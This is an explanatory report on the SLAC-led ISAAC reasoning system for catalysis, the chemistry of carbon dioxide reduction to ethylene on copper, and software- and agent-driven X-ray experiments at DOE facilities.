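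The lithium study also shows how the analysis itself could create an anomaly. Its software fits the same simple circuit model to every sample's electrical measurements. This makes the samples easy to compare, but a sample may look abnormal because the model fits it poorly. An agent that receives only the fitted numbers could produce a false chemical explanation for the poor fit. ISAAC would face a similar risk if it applied one spectral analysis to every catalyst.

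Results can also vary between laboratories, a concern that helped motivate the SLAC-led study that UC Santa Barbara described. A common schema makes results from different reactors easier to compare, but it cannot correct errors caused by a faulty temperature sensor or a leak.

### How far traceability helps

The designers' main answer to such errors is that every conclusion "stays traceable" to its evidence. A chemist who doubts a score can follow the citations back to the measurements, calculations and papers behind it. Combining verdicts by a fixed rule is also better than asking a language model to rate its own confidence, because the same verdicts should always give the same score.

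Traceability works well for catching a misread spectrum, because an expert can open the spectrum and check it. It can also expose double counting when two verdicts cite the same record identifier. It works less well when one verdict cites the record and the other cites a journal article that reports the same data, unless someone has linked the article to the record. Citations also can't reveal a relevant paper that the agent failed to find or an explanation that it never considered.

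Checking also takes time. If an inquiry produces 200 verdicts and an expert needs ten minutes for each, a full check takes about 33 hours. A sensible user would start with the verdicts that affect confidence most. In the silver example, that means checking the spectrum first, because removing it lowers confidence from 86% to 60%, while removing the calculation lowers it to 67%.

Outside scientists cannot do these checks at present, because only the team at the participating laboratories has access to ISAAC's repository of shared evidence and the separate Discovery Platform where its agents work. Access will extend to "selected DOE-funded efforts" as the project grows, and researchers with DOE funding can ask to take part. Scientists without access would have to rely on whatever evidence the team publishes with a claim based on ISAAC.

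### Code, papers and missing tests

Some of ISAAC's software is public, in three repositories on the project's GitHub page, ISAAC DOE. One contains the specification for the records, with examples and a wiki. Another is from a hackathon in April 2026. The page does not explain the purpose of the third, mkmISAAC, but chemists often use "mkm" for microkinetic modelling, which calculates the overall rate of a reaction from its individual steps, so the code may do that.

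The public material on ISAAC mostly covers data storage. None of the database tables that raven-ai reproduces is specifically for hypotheses, verdicts or confidence scores, and SLAC's website gives no formula for the scores. There also seems to be no scientific paper about ISAAC yet. *Progress and Prospect of AI in ARPES Workflow* (2026), a review of AI in a method for measuring electrons in solids, cites the website when it refers to ISAAC.

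Sokaras nevertheless describes ISAAC as a working tool. "With ISAAC, we can now reason across the entire body of evidence at once," he said in the SLAC article that Stanford University republished. The software may be able to take in all that evidence, but the team would need to test it on questions with known answers to see whether it reaches correct conclusions.

One good test would use about 50 disputes over catalysts that later experiments settled. The team would give ISAAC only the evidence available before each dispute ended and record its scores. Explanations with a score of 86% should be right about 86% of the time. If all 50 had scores near that level, the statistical uncertainty would be about five percentage points, just enough to tell a success rate of 86% from one of 96%. The team would also have to account for the possibility that a language model learned the answers in training.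 New experiments would avoid this problem but take longer.

DOE's AI consortium could help with such a test. It plans to rigorously evaluate how AI methods speed up scientific work and to rank AI models on a leaderboard. A useful comparison would be between ISAAC and a simpler system, such as the same language model and tools without the confidence scores. If the simpler system did equally well, the scores would still make ISAAC's conclusions easier to check, but not more accurate.

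### Does the October award use ISAAC?

The new project probably uses ISAAC, but neither DOE nor the laboratories have confirmed it. Sokaras leads both projects, and all three national laboratories known to be in the new one also belong to ISAAC. Both projects study how catalysts work. ISAAC plans to open its platform to selected DOE-funded projects, which would allow the new team to use it. The team has about nine months, so it has a strong reason to use software it already knows.

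The official descriptions are less helpful. SLAC's summary of the award names no reasoning system, Berkeley Lab lists only the project's title, and Caltech's summary of what is probably the same project does not mention ISAAC. The illustration in SLAC's announcement shows a network that receives input from a light bulb, a magnified chart, an open book and a database. These could stand for ISAAC's hypotheses, spectral analysis, literature and repository, but they would suit many other scientific AI systems. The team could also build on the agent software that DOE offers to all Genesis Mission projects.

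If the team uses ISAAC, the main new work would probably be connecting it to the instruments. ISAAC is already designed to request measurements, and the award could let it send those requests directly to a beamline or reactor. The repository might also hold the earlier measurements a project of this size needs, but SLAC has not said how many comparable catalysts it contains.

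## Carbon dioxide to ethylene on copper: a test of what a catalytic rule must explain

ISAAC's example reaction, the electrical conversion of carbon dioxide to ethylene, is a plausible subject for the SLAC-led project and a hard test for any rule about catalysts. Copper can make ethylene, but it also makes several other products and does not last long. *Electrocatalytic CO2 reduction to multi-carbon products with copper-based materials* (Li, 2026) attributes the difficulty of combining high activity, a single product and long life to three simultaneous processes: the transfer of many electrons, the joining of carbon atoms and the release of hydrogen.

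### How a current makes ethylene

The reaction takes place in an electrolysis cell, where two electrodes touch a salt solution called the electrolyte. A power supply moves electrons from one electrode to the other, which carries the copper. Water splits into oxygen and hydrogen ions at the first electrode. Carbon dioxide sticks to the copper, takes up electrons and hydrogen, loses an oxygen atom as water and becomes carbon monoxide (CO).

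The CO may leave the surface as a gas, or it may take up more hydrogen and become methane. Two fragments with one carbon atom each may also join, which leads to ethylene or ethanol. Some of the electrons go into making hydrogen gas from the water instead of these carbon products.

| Product | Overall reaction | Electrons per molecule |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 2 H⁺ + 2 e⁻ → H₂ | 2 |
| Carbon monoxide | CO₂ + 2 H⁺ + 2 e⁻ → CO + H₂O | 2 |
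| Methane | CO₂ + 8 H⁺ + 8 e⁻ → CH₄ + 2 H₂O | 8 |
| Ethylene | 2 CO₂ + 12 H⁺ + 12 e⁻ → C₂H₄ + 4 H₂O | 12 |
| Ethanol | 2 CO₂ + 12 H⁺ + 12 e⁻ → C₂H₅OH + 3 H₂O | 12 |

Chemists usually report the result as a faradaic efficiency, the share of the electric charge that goes into one product:

faradaic efficiency = nFN/Q,

where n is the number of electrons per molecule, F the Faraday constant (96,485 coulombs per mole), N the number of moles of the product and Q the total charge.

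Faradaic efficiency can differ a lot from selectivity. Suppose ethylene has a faradaic efficiency of 60% and CO has the other 40%. Of every 120 electrons, 72 make six molecules of ethylene and 48 make 24 molecules of CO, so only a third of the converted carbon ends up in ethylene. If the other 40% had gone into hydrogen instead, all the converted carbon would be in ethylene.

### The Sabatier principle and the volcano plot

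For a single molecule, the formula that links a step's rate to its barrier becomes

k = A exp(−E/k_BT),

where E is still the barrier, A is a constant for the step and the Boltzmann constant k_B replaces the gas constant. For reactions at surfaces, chemists often state energies in electronvolts (eV) per molecule, and 0.1 eV is about 9.6 kilojoules per mole. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, k_BT is 0.0259 eV. Lowering a barrier by 0.1 eV therefore speeds up the step by exp(0.1/0.0259), or about 48-fold.

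Chemists call the advantage of moderate binding the Sabatier principle, after the French chemist Paul Sabatier. It follows from the rate formula if barriers depend on binding. Let s be the binding strength in eV, and suppose that stronger binding makes the intermediate easier to form but harder to remove:

- barrier to form it: 0.9 − s/2
- barrier to remove it: 0.3 + s/2

The numbers are invented. A sequence of steps cannot run faster than its slowest step, so the higher of the two barriers sets the rate.

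| Binding strength (eV) | Barrier to form (eV) | Barrier to remove (eV) | Rate compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1/2,300 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1/48 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1/48 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1/2,300 |

On a graph of the logarithm of the rate against binding strength, these points form two straight slopes that meet at a peak. Chemists call this graph a volcano plot. Its appeal is that one descriptor, the binding strength, predicts the activity of every metal on the graph.

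Theory supports the assumption that barriers change in proportion to binding. In *Universal transition state scaling relations for (de)hydrogenation over transition metals*, Wang, Petzold and colleagues (2011) used DFT to study 249 reactions that add or remove hydrogen on metals, and found that the energies at the top of the barriers also followed straight-line relations.

### Scaling relations and their limits

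A reaction with a dozen electron transfers has many intermediates, and in principle each could need a different binding strength. In practice the strengths are linked. Abild-Pedersen, Greeley and colleagues (2007), in *Scaling Properties of Adsorption Energies for Hydrogen-Containing Molecules on Transition-Metal Surfaces*, calculated how carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and sulphur atoms bind to a range of metals, with and without hydrogen attached. For an atom A with x hydrogen atoms, they found

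ΔE(AHₓ) = γ ΔE(A) + ξ, with γ = (x_max − x)/x_max.

Here ΔE is the adsorption energy, x_max is the largest number of hydrogen atoms that A can hold, and ξ is a constant that does not depend on the metal. Carbon can hold four, so γ is 3/4 for CH, 1/2 for CH₂ and 1/4 for CH₃. The fitted slopes for CH₃ were 0.24 and 0.28, close to the predicted 0.25. The slopes follow this pattern because a carbon atom is most stable at a certain density of surrounding electrons. Each hydrogen atom supplies about a quarter of that density, and the metal supplies the rest.

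These scaling relations save a lot of computing, since one calculation for bare carbon gives estimates for a whole family of molecules, but they also restrict what a chemist can tune. If a different metal binds carbon 0.4 eV more strongly, it binds CH about 0.3 eV more strongly, CH₂ 0.2 eV and CH₃ 0.1 eV. Turning CH into CH₂ then becomes 0.1 eV less favourable, as does turning CH₂ into CH₃. No metal on the line makes one of these steps easier and the other harder. Mixing two metals does not necessarily avoid this restriction, because the alloys that Abild-Pedersen and colleagues tested fell on the same lines when the molecules sat in equivalent positions. Jones, Studt and colleagues extended the approach to molecules with two carbon atoms, including ethylene, in *Scaling relationships for adsorption energies of C2 hydrocarbons on transition metal surfaces*.

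The lines are approximate, with an average deviation of 0.13 eV, which corresponds to a factor of about 150 in a rate at 300 kelvin. For CH₃, comparing the same position on every metal reduced the deviation to 0.06 eV. The lines are accurate enough to separate good metals from very poor ones, whose binding energies differ by several eV, but not to predict which of two similar pathways will be faster.

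### Why 0.06 eV decides the product

If the barriers of two competing pathways differ by Δ and everything else is equal, the favoured product's share is

S = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/k_BT)).

For Δ = 0.06 eV at 300 kelvin, the favoured pathway is about ten times as fast as the other, which gives a selectivity of 91%. Govindarajan, Kastlunger and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the intrinsic activity of electrocatalysts for sustainable energy conversion*, found that this formula gave results identical to those from a simulation of a whole small reaction network. As Δ went from −0.05 to +0.05 eV, the share of one product rose from 12% to 87%.

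Small changes in energy can therefore cause large changes in the mix of products. The National Taipei University of Technology (NTUT) describes a way of preparing copper catalysts that raised the ratio of ethylene to methane from 0.37 to 42. By the formula, a shift of 0.12 eV would be enough to cause this 114-fold change.

The formula leaves out coverage, the share of the surface that CO occupies. Two CO molecules have to meet before they can join, so the rate of joining is roughly proportional to the square of the coverage, while the rate of adding hydrogen to a single CO is proportional to the coverage. If coverage falls from 40% to 10%, the rate of joining relative to hydrogenation falls by a factor of four, as much as if the barrier to joining had risen by 0.036 eV. In *Surface Coverage as an Important Parameter for Predicting Selectivity Trends*, Morrison, Ramdin and colleagues (2022)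 argue that the coverage of reacting molecules is crucial to selectivity and that earlier DFT models had not accounted for it.

### Calculation against measurement

Govindarajan and colleagues put the typical DFT error for reaction energies at about 0.15 eV, enough to change a calculated rate by a factor of 300. More recent tests on surfaces give similar errors. In *Practical and accurate density functionals for transition-metal heterogeneous catalysis*, Shi and Berkelbach (2026) compared several versions of DFT with 39 measured adsorption energies. A version designed for metal surfaces was off by 0.19 eV on average. Their new method reduced this to 0.12 eV, the best result so far for that data set, but required up to 40 times as much computation.

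The table shows what such errors do to a prediction of 91% selectivity, which requires a gap of 0.06 eV between the barriers.

| Error in the calculated gap | Range for the true gap | Range for the true selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 eV | 0.03 to 0.09 eV | 76% to 97% |
| 0.05 eV | 0.01 to 0.11 eV | 60% to 99% |
| 0.15 eV | −0.09 to 0.21 eV | 3% to over 99.9% |

An error of 0.15 eV in the calculation leaves the dominant product uncertain. Govindarajan and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" for DFT to predict selectivity with reasonable uncertainty unless one product makes up more than 99%.

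That may be too pessimistic, because errors partly cancel between similar cases and some surface steps are easier to calculate than expected. *An Experimental Benchmark for the Barrier Height of an On-Surface Reaction* compares DFT with a precisely measured barrier for hydrogen oxidation on platinum and finds an error of only 0.025 eV. If the gap were off by that much, a predicted ratio of 10 to 1 could actually be anywhere between 4 to 1 and 27 to 1, which is still useful. However, the measurement covered only one reaction on platinum, and calculations for copper electrodes also have to approximate the water, the ions and the voltage.

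Even CO on bare copper is hard to model accurately. *Improving Molecule–Metal Surface Reaction Networks Using the Meta-Generalized Gradient Approximation* gives adsorption energies of −0.53, −0.84 and −0.87 eV from three versions of DFT, compared with a measured value of −0.57 eV. All three versions place the molecule in a hollow between copper atoms, whereas experiments find it on top of a single atom. The first version comes close to the measured energy only because its errors happen to cancel. An AI agent that ranked methods only by their agreement with the measured energy would choose that version and could then trust it where the errors no longer cancel.

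Experiments are much better at determining the size of the gap. If a chemist measures a selectivity of 91%, plus or minus two percentage points, the formula gives a gap between 0.054 and 0.067 eV. This is more than 20 times as precise as a calculation with an error of 0.15 eV. But the measurement doesn't show which two steps the gap separates, so chemists need calculations, spectra or further tests to identify them. ISAAC combines all three, which makes sense for this reaction.

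### Why copper, and why the liquid matters

Copper is the only pure metal that turns carbon dioxide into hydrocarbons with two or more carbon atoms. The usual explanation is the Sabatier principle. Gold and silver bind CO so weakly that it mostly leaves, and metals such as platinum bind it too tightly. Copper binds it moderately, so it stays long enough to react without blocking the surface.

Martirez and Carter (2026), in *C–C Bond Formation during Electrochemical CO2 Reduction on Pristine Cu(100)*, doubt that copper is unusual because of how strongly it binds CO. They note that silver also holds CO stably and that nickel, palladium and platinum hold it more strongly, yet none of these metals makes much beyond CO. They suggest that copper is unusual because it efficiently adds hydrogen to CO several times. If they are right, a rule based only on how strongly a metal binds CO would use the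 wrong descriptor, even if it correctly placed copper at the top of a volcano plot.

A rule about the metal alone would also miss much of what controls the product. Govindarajan and colleagues compared published results for copper, gold and platinum catalysts with different structures. After they corrected for surface area, activities differed by a factor of only 5 to 30. Changing the electrolyte can have at least as large an effect:

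- **Positive ions.** Replacing lithium ions with caesium ions made the conversion of CO to two-carbon products on copper, and of carbon dioxide to CO on silver, up to 15 to 50 times as fast. Methane and hydrogen hardly changed.
- **Negative ions.** Ions that can donate hydrogen, such as those in buffer solutions, increased the current that goes into methane about 100-fold at −0.8 volts. Ethylene and ethanol hardly changed.
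- **Acidity.** At −0.6 volts on the reversible hydrogen scale, copper made two-carbon products over 1,000 times as fast at pH 13 as at pH 7.

Caesium probably has this effect because its ions hold a less bulky shell of water than lithium ions do, so more of them can crowd close to the electrode. This strengthens the electric field there and stabilises certain intermediates. A 15-fold gain can change the main product. If ethylene started with a fifth of the current and hydrogen with the rest, multiplying only the ethylene current by 15 would raise ethylene's share to 79%.

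The effect of acidity mostly comes from the choice of voltage scale, because the rate of making two-carbon products depends on the voltage on the standard hydrogen scale. Between pH 7 and pH 13, the gap between that scale and the reversible hydrogen scale grows by about 0.35 volts, close to the 0.36 volts that researchers observe. This is a good example of a mechanistic rule because it predicts a number and implies that the slowest step takes up an electron without a hydrogen ion.

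According to ISAAC's website, a working catalyst is governed by the catalyst, the interface and the electrolyte at once, "each obeying different physics". The number of possible combinations is very large. Caltech, for example, expects its separate electrochemistry project to choose from more than 10 billion combinations of gases, electrolytes and operating conditions.

### A surface that rebuilds itself

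The copper surface that catalyzes the reaction differs from the one a chemist puts into the cell. Air forms a thin layer of oxide on the metal, and part of that layer dissolves when the electrode enters the liquid. Once the voltage is on, the dissolved copper redeposits on the surface, often in different places and shapes.

In *Recognizing the Universality of Copper Reconstruction Via Dissolution–Redeposition*, Tomc, Bele and colleagues (2025) photographed the same spots under an electron microscope before and after the reaction started. They examined foil, nanoparticles, nanowires, oxide films and porous electrodes, and found that copper had dissolved and resettled on all of them. A film with a thick oxide layer released 2.7 times as much copper into the liquid as plain foil and changed shape far more.

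In a second experiment, they used the same kind of foil throughout and varied only the delay before applying the voltage. Some pieces sat in the liquid for ten minutes first, while others had no delay. The pieces with the delay made more ethylene and hydrogen and less CO and methane, and needed less voltage for the same current. Their surface area was only slightly larger, so the individual sites must have become more active. A database that recorded both samples as "copper foil" and omitted the delay would contain two contradictory results with nothing to explain the difference.

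The starting shape still has some influence. Toleukhanova, Albertini and Tileli (2026), in *Quasi-Operando Liquid-Phase Electron Imaging of Metallic Copper Nanocubes*, watched tiny copper cubes in liquid during the reaction. Copper dissolved and resettled as well, but the cubes' edges attracted the new clumps, which does not happen with other shapes.

Rebuilding is not always harmful, either. *Identical-location electron microscopy for the discovery of heterogeneous catalysts' dynamics* describes an experiment in which researchers reversed the reaction for two seconds every two minutes. Over 23 hours, the foil grew branching structures and made steadily more ethylene. The liquid contained about 38 times as much dissolved copper as it did in a run at constant voltage. According to *Ligand-Modulated Release of Copper Active Sites Extends Ethylene Production in CO2 Electroreduction*, early roughening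 can make copper more active, but continued rebuilding eventually removes the roughness.

The active sites on such a surface are difficult to identify because a small fraction of the atoms may produce most of the product. Govindarajan and colleagues estimate that atoms at steps and edges on gold are 20 to 100 times as active as those on flat areas. If 5% of the atoms are 100 times as active as the rest, they produce 84% of the CO. A measurement that averages over all the atoms would mostly describe the other 95%. Operando X-ray measurements can follow the changes while the catalyst works, but they have the same problem.

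### The dispute over how the carbon atoms join

For years most chemists have assumed that ethylene formation begins when two CO molecules join on the copper surface. Many DFT studies found little or no energy barrier to this step on Cu(100), a flat face of copper that has its atoms in a square pattern and favours ethylene over methane.

Martirez and Carter used a more accurate method to recalculate the barrier for two CO molecules to join. They applied a detailed quantum calculation to a cluster of 17 copper atoms and the molecules on it, and used DFT for the surrounding metal. The barrier was 0.71 eV, compared with 0.36 eV from DFT alone. They then compared joining with its main competitor, the addition of hydrogen to CO to form COH. At zero volts in acid, after corrections for temperature and voltage, the barrier for hydrogenation was 0.21 eV lower, making it about 3,000 times as fast.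 Its advantage grew at the negative voltages where copper makes ethylene. They conclude that ethylene on this surface forms from fragments that already carry hydrogen.

Spectra support the other side. *Probing Electrocatalyst Design for Product Selectivity in CO2 Reduction* describes Raman measurements, which use scattered laser light to detect the vibrations of molecules on the surface. The measurements link ethylene to CO that stands upright at the edges of steps, which gives a signal at 2,040 to 2,060 cm⁻¹. CO that bridges two copper atoms gives a lower signal, at about 2,020 to 2,030 cm⁻¹. CO at isolated defects (about 2,092 cm⁻¹) stays trapped or leaves the surface instead of joining another CO. Kim and colleagues, whom Martirez and Carter cite, also used infrared measurements and found CO molecules joining directly on copper with many defects, mainly at the boundaries between crystal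 grains.

Neither case is complete. The spectra show which CO is present when ethylene forms, but that CO could be there as the raw material for COH. Martirez and Carter also criticise an earlier infrared study that claimed to have detected the joined molecule on Cu(100), because its interpretation assumed that no COH could form. In their own mechanism, COH hardly moves on the surface, with a barrier of about 0.85 eV, so two of them can meet only when the surface is crowded, at around −0.7 volts or below. But experiments on Cu(100) in neutral solution detected ethylene from about −0.4 volts. To explain ethylene at this milder voltage, Martirez and Carter need a more mobile fragment with more hydrogen, which they have not yet identified.

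Both sides could also be right about different surfaces. The calculation applies to a perfect crystal face, while the spectra and infrared results come from rough copper with steps and grain boundaries. After the rebuilding that Tomc and colleagues observed, a working electrode is probably more like the rough copper. The calculation is therefore stronger evidence against the old explanation on ideal Cu(100) than on a practical catalyst. Chemists also disagree about whether the active atoms are fully metallic or keep a partial positive charge from the oxide.

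This dispute is a realistic example of the double-counting problem for an AI system such as ISAAC, because many of the DFT papers that support the joining of CO share the same approximations and therefore the same likely error.

### Why the ethylene stops

Industrial cells would have to run for 40,000 to 60,000 hours, about five to seven years, to keep equipment costs down. Most copper cells struggle to reach 100 hours under industrial conditions, according to *Role of the Copper Microstructure on Ethylene Stability during CO2 Electrolysis* (Kok, Kolobov and colleagues, 2026). To investigate why, the researchers used a 500-nanometre layer of copper on a porous sheet of PTFE, a non-stick plastic.

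At a current of 200 milliamperes per square centimetre, the main gas product changed from ethylene to hydrogen within 100 minutes. Methane rose briefly during this change, possibly because too little CO remained on the surface for carbon atoms to bond with each other. The team stopped separate runs after 10, 40, 80 and 100 minutes and examined the electrodes. After 80 minutes the rim held 10% more copper than the centre. After 100 minutes much of the copper in the centre had gone, and large islands at the rim blocked the pores that supply carbon dioxide.

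Kok and colleagues propose that ethylene production falls because copper moves across the electrode towards the electrical contact, whereas many earlier studies attributed the loss to changes in the exposed crystal faces. Current enters their electrode at the rim, and because the thin copper layer conducts poorly, the voltage is more negative there. Dissolved copper is positively charged and settles preferentially where the voltage is most negative. To test this, they connected only the upper half of the electrode, which increased the greatest distance to a contact from 0.75 to 1.5 centimetres. Ethylene production fell sooner, and the copper again moved towards the contact. Changes in the crystal faces alone would not easily explain why the position of the contact matters so much.

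Coatings that evened out the voltage or made the liquid near the copper more alkaline extended the electrode's life up to tenfold. Better designs last even longer. *新研究实现安培级二氧化碳电还原制多碳产物* (朱, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes copper nanowires with a faradaic efficiency of 88.1% for products with two or more carbon atoms. The electrode ran stably for over 38 hours at 800 milliamperes per square centimetre, four times the current in Kok's test. Its activity and selectivity are excellent, but 38 hours is less than a thousandth of the 40,000 hours that industry needs.

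A rule that covers stability would therefore have to include the electrode's shape and wiring as well as the binding energies on its surface. Kok and colleagues report that copper lasts about 100 times as long in cells that press it against a membrane as in the kind of flow cell they used. If Sokaras's team studies this reaction, it will have to repeat its ageing tests in more than one type of cell before attributing a difference in lifetime to the catalyst.

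## X-ray experiments run and interpreted by software

The surface of a copper catalyst changes structure once the voltage is on, so chemists have to measure it during the reaction to learn what the active catalyst looks like. X-rays can reach the surface through a window and a thin layer of liquid, but the data need interpretation.

### Charge and neighbours from X-ray spectra

In an absorption measurement, researchers send X-rays of a known energy through the sample and compare the intensity before (I₀) and after (I):

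absorption = ln(I₀/I).

They then change the energy slightly and repeat. Copper's absorption jumps at about 8,979 eV, the energy needed to knock out one of the atom's innermost electrons. Chemists call this jump an absorption edge. Each element has edges at its own energies, so researchers can tune the beam to copper and largely ignore everything else in the cell.

The position of the edge indicates the atom's charge. A copper atom that has lost electrons to oxygen binds the remaining ones more tightly, so the edge of copper(II) oxide lies a few electronvolts above that of the metal, with copper(I) oxide in between. The shape of the edge is also informative. *Demonstration of an AI-driven workflow for dynamic x-ray spectroscopy* (Du, Wolfman and colleagues, 2025) describes a platinum catalyst with a tall peak at the edge, called the white line. The peak comes from inner electrons jumping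 into empty outer states. As hydrogen reduces the platinum, these states fill and the peak shrinks.

Above the edge, the ejected electron travels outwards as a wave, and neighbouring atoms reflect part of it. The reflected wave interferes with the outgoing one, which produces ripples in the spectrum. Neighbours at a distance R contribute a ripple roughly proportional to

N sin(2kR + φ),

where N is the number of neighbours, φ a correction that depends on the elements involved, and k the electron's wavenumber, which grows with the square root of its energy. One full ripple takes up a range of about π/R in k. That is 1.6 per ångström (a tenth of a nanometre) for oxygen at 1.95 Å, as in copper oxides, and 1.2 for copper at 2.56 Å, as in the metal. The spacing of the ripples therefore gives the distance to the neighbours, and their height gives the number.

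X-ray emission spectroscopy measures the X-rays an atom gives off when another electron drops into the gap left by the ejected one. Each X-ray's energy equals the difference between the two levels. Some of these emission lines depend on how many unpaired electrons the atom has. Others come from the outermost electrons and can distinguish carbon, nitrogen and oxygen neighbours, which look almost alike in absorption ripples. These outer-electron lines are hundreds of times weaker than the strongest lines, so they need longer exposures.

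Both methods average over every atom of the element in the beam. The 500-nanometre copper film in the ageing tests by Kok and colleagues is roughly 2,500 atomic layers thick. If it were smooth, less than 0.1% of its atoms would be at the surface. Tiny particles suit these methods much better because about half the atoms in a two-nanometre particle are at the surface.

### Operando cells and beam damage

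An operando cell is a small reactor with a window that X-rays can pass through, usually a thin plastic film. For the copper reaction, the cell also needs electrodes, a supply of carbon dioxide and an outlet to an instrument that measures the products. The X-rays show only what the copper looks like, so researchers need the product measurement to know whether it is making ethylene.

The liquid layer has to be thin because one millimetre of water absorbs about half the X-rays at copper's absorption edge. But a thin layer may trap bubbles or restrict the flow of carbon dioxide, which may make the catalyst behave differently from one in an ordinary reactor.

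The beam can also change the sample. X-rays break water into reactive fragments, some of which add electrons to copper while others remove them. A beam of 10¹¹ X-rays per second at 9,000 eV carries only 0.14 milliwatts, but if one cubic millimetre of water absorbs half of that, the dose is about 70 joules per kilogram every second. Narrowing the same beam from 1 millimetre to 0.1 millimetres wide raises the dose 100-fold.

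This kind of damage is easy to mistake for chemistry. For example, copper oxide that turns to metal under the beam gives the same spectrum as oxide reduced by the voltage. Measuring the products may not reveal the damage, because a one-square-millimetre spot is only 1% of a one-square-centimetre electrode, and the output would hardly change if that spot stopped working. A better check is to keep the reaction running with the shutter closed and then compare the exposed spot with a fresh one.

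### Software that chooses the next X-ray energy

A conventional X-ray absorption scan measures hundreds of energies, although most of the information is near the absorption edge. At Argonne's Advanced Photon Source, Du and colleagues had software choose the energies using a form of Bayesian optimisation. The software gives more weight to energies where the spectrum estimated so far is steep or sharply curved, and where it differs from any mixture of two reference spectra taken at the start and end of the process. It gives little weight to the flat region below the edge.

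In a live test, the program measured eight spectra of nickel in a battery electrode as the battery discharged. Each spectrum took 60 points and about 180 seconds. A dense scan of the same range would have needed 501 points and an estimated 775 seconds. The time fell proportionally less than the number of points because the computing took time and the motors had to travel further between energies.

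Comparing the algorithm with a dense scan somewhat overstates its benefit. When the researchers replayed old data from a superconductor, the algorithm needed 34 points to reproduce a 218-point spectrum accurately, but evenly spaced points achieved the same accuracy with about 65. Even spacing would therefore have provided most of the saving. The algorithm had a larger advantage when they replayed data from a platinum catalyst. It needed about 40 of the 238 points, while evenly spaced points still had more than ten times the target error after 70, mainly because they missed the top of the narrow white line.

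For a copper electrode that stops making ethylene within 100 minutes, the shorter scan would give 33 spectra instead of seven. This could show whether the copper's charge changes before or after ethylene production drops. The advantage would be smaller at beamlines that sweep the energy continuously and can record a full spectrum in seconds.

People still chose the reference spectra and adjusted the scoring for each material. The choice of references affects the conclusion as well as the speed. The researchers estimated how far a reaction had progressed by fitting each spectrum as a mixture of two references. If the only references were copper(II) oxide and copper metal, the fit would report copper(I) oxide as a blend of the two. The blend would fit poorly, but the error would be missed unless a person or a program checked the fit.

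### Software that chooses the next sample at SLAC

SLAC's synchrotron, SSRL, hosted an early experiment in which a program selected the samples. In *On-the-fly Closed-loop Autonomous Materials Discovery via Bayesian Active Learning* (2020), Kusne, Yu and colleagues used a program called CAMEO to search 177 spots on a wafer coated with germanium, antimony and tellurium in varying proportions. They wanted the composition whose optical properties change most between its glassy and crystalline states, because a large change is useful for optical memory.

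The measurement was X-ray diffraction. A crystal reflects X-rays strongly only at angles θ that satisfy

nλ = 2d sin θ,

where λ is the wavelength, d the distance between planes of atoms and n a whole number. The resulting pattern of peaks works as a fingerprint of the crystal structure. CAMEO first chose spots that would show where one structure gives way to another. Once this map was 80% settled, it switched to looking for the best optical property, using the map as a guide because materials often perform best near such boundaries.

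CAMEO found the best composition after 19 cycles and about 10 hours, whereas measuring all 177 spots would have taken over 90 hours. A fairer comparison is with a standard Bayesian search that ignored crystal structure. In simulations on the completed data, CAMEO was on average up to about 20 measurements ahead of that search.

The experiment was not fully automatic. People made the wafer and recorded its optical response in advance. In every cycle, an expert had to turn the raw optical data for the chosen spot into the number that CAMEO was meant to maximise.

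The result itself is convincing. The new material's optical bandgap changes by 0.76 eV between the two states, compared with 0.23 eV for the standard material. Kusne and colleagues reproduced its properties on several wafers, examined its structure under an electron microscope and built a device that survived 30,000 switching cycles. None of these checks relied on CAMEO's analysis of the diffraction patterns. *Real-time Multi-instrument Autonomous Discovery of Novel Phase-change Memory Materials* (2026) describes a later system that combined diffraction and electrical data in one model and finished a similar task in five hours.

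Using absorption spectra to choose the next measurement is less developed. *A modular framework for collaborative human-AI, multi-modal and multi-beamline synchrotron experiments* (2025) describes two linked beamlines, one for diffraction and one for absorption. The absorption software reported its findings, but only the diffraction results determined which measurements were added to the queue. A catalyst project that relies on absorption spectra would have to let those results guide the experiment too.

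### Language models at the beamline

Setting up such experiments used to require a lot of programming. At Brookhaven, a basic autonomous run took about six hours to prepare and typically needed three experts, in measurement, analysis and optimisation. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues replaced much of this work with AI agents built on Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic. One scientist could then set up an experiment in about two hours. The agents ran the beamline for more than 50 hours across three sessions, mapping how tiny rods line up in a film.

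The language models wrote and connected code that called established programs for instrument control, X-ray analysis and Bayesian optimisation. The models did not calculate the results themselves. When the scientist asked for a change, such as a new objective, the first measurement of the modified experiment came a median of 22 minutes later.

The complete record of messages shows who caught which errors. Agents found many by reading code and logs, and they also corrected the scientist, who once gave a value that was wrong by a factor of ten. The scientist noticed different problems, mostly by looking at plots. In one case, the software had assigned orientations to spots with no valid peak. In another, an agent had confirmed that the minimum step was 0.01 millimetres, but the plotted positions were still 0.05 millimetres apart because the setting, though correct in the configuration, had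 no effect on the instrument.

In the third session, the scientist caught 26% of the errors made by the specialised agents, up from 12% in each of the first two. The study covers one scientist at one beamline, so these percentages may not apply elsewhere. Still, a team that removed the scientist to save time would probably have kept some of the false orientations. The study is especially relevant to Sokaras's project because it involved researchers from Brookhaven and Berkeley Lab, the project's two known partners.

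### SYNAPS-I

SYNAPS-I is a Genesis Mission project to build shared AI models for DOE's X-ray and neutron facilities. Berkeley Lab leads it, with Argonne, Brookhaven, Oak Ridge and SLAC as partners. Berkeley Lab says the project will cover imaging instruments at seven facilities. It expands the name as "Synergistic Neutron and Photon Autonomous Science – Imaging", though other descriptions end with "Intelligence".

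Much of the work is segmentation, or labelling the parts of an image. In an X-ray image of a battery, for example, software would mark which pixels belong to the electrode and which to a crack. The 60 researchers are adapting two open image models from Meta, SAM 3 and DINOv3. They chose open models because unpublished data must stay on secure government systems, according to the Advanced Light Source, Berkeley Lab's synchrotron.

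SLAC's part is a "one-click" system for three-dimensional imaging at SSRL. According to Stanford University, Johanna Nelson Weker, a lead scientist there, expects the system to cut analysis "from months to minutes" and let visitors leave with results ready to publish.

For a catalyst project, SYNAPS-I could help track changes in shape, such as the copper islands that blocked the pores in Kok's electrodes. It is less clearly useful for determining the charge of copper atoms, which requires spectra. Berkeley Lab's *How a Machine Learning Pipeline Could Accelerate Innovation* (2026) says the project will embed AI "directly into the analysis workflow". Visiting scientists will therefore need a way to check the labels, particularly if they publish straight from the beamline.

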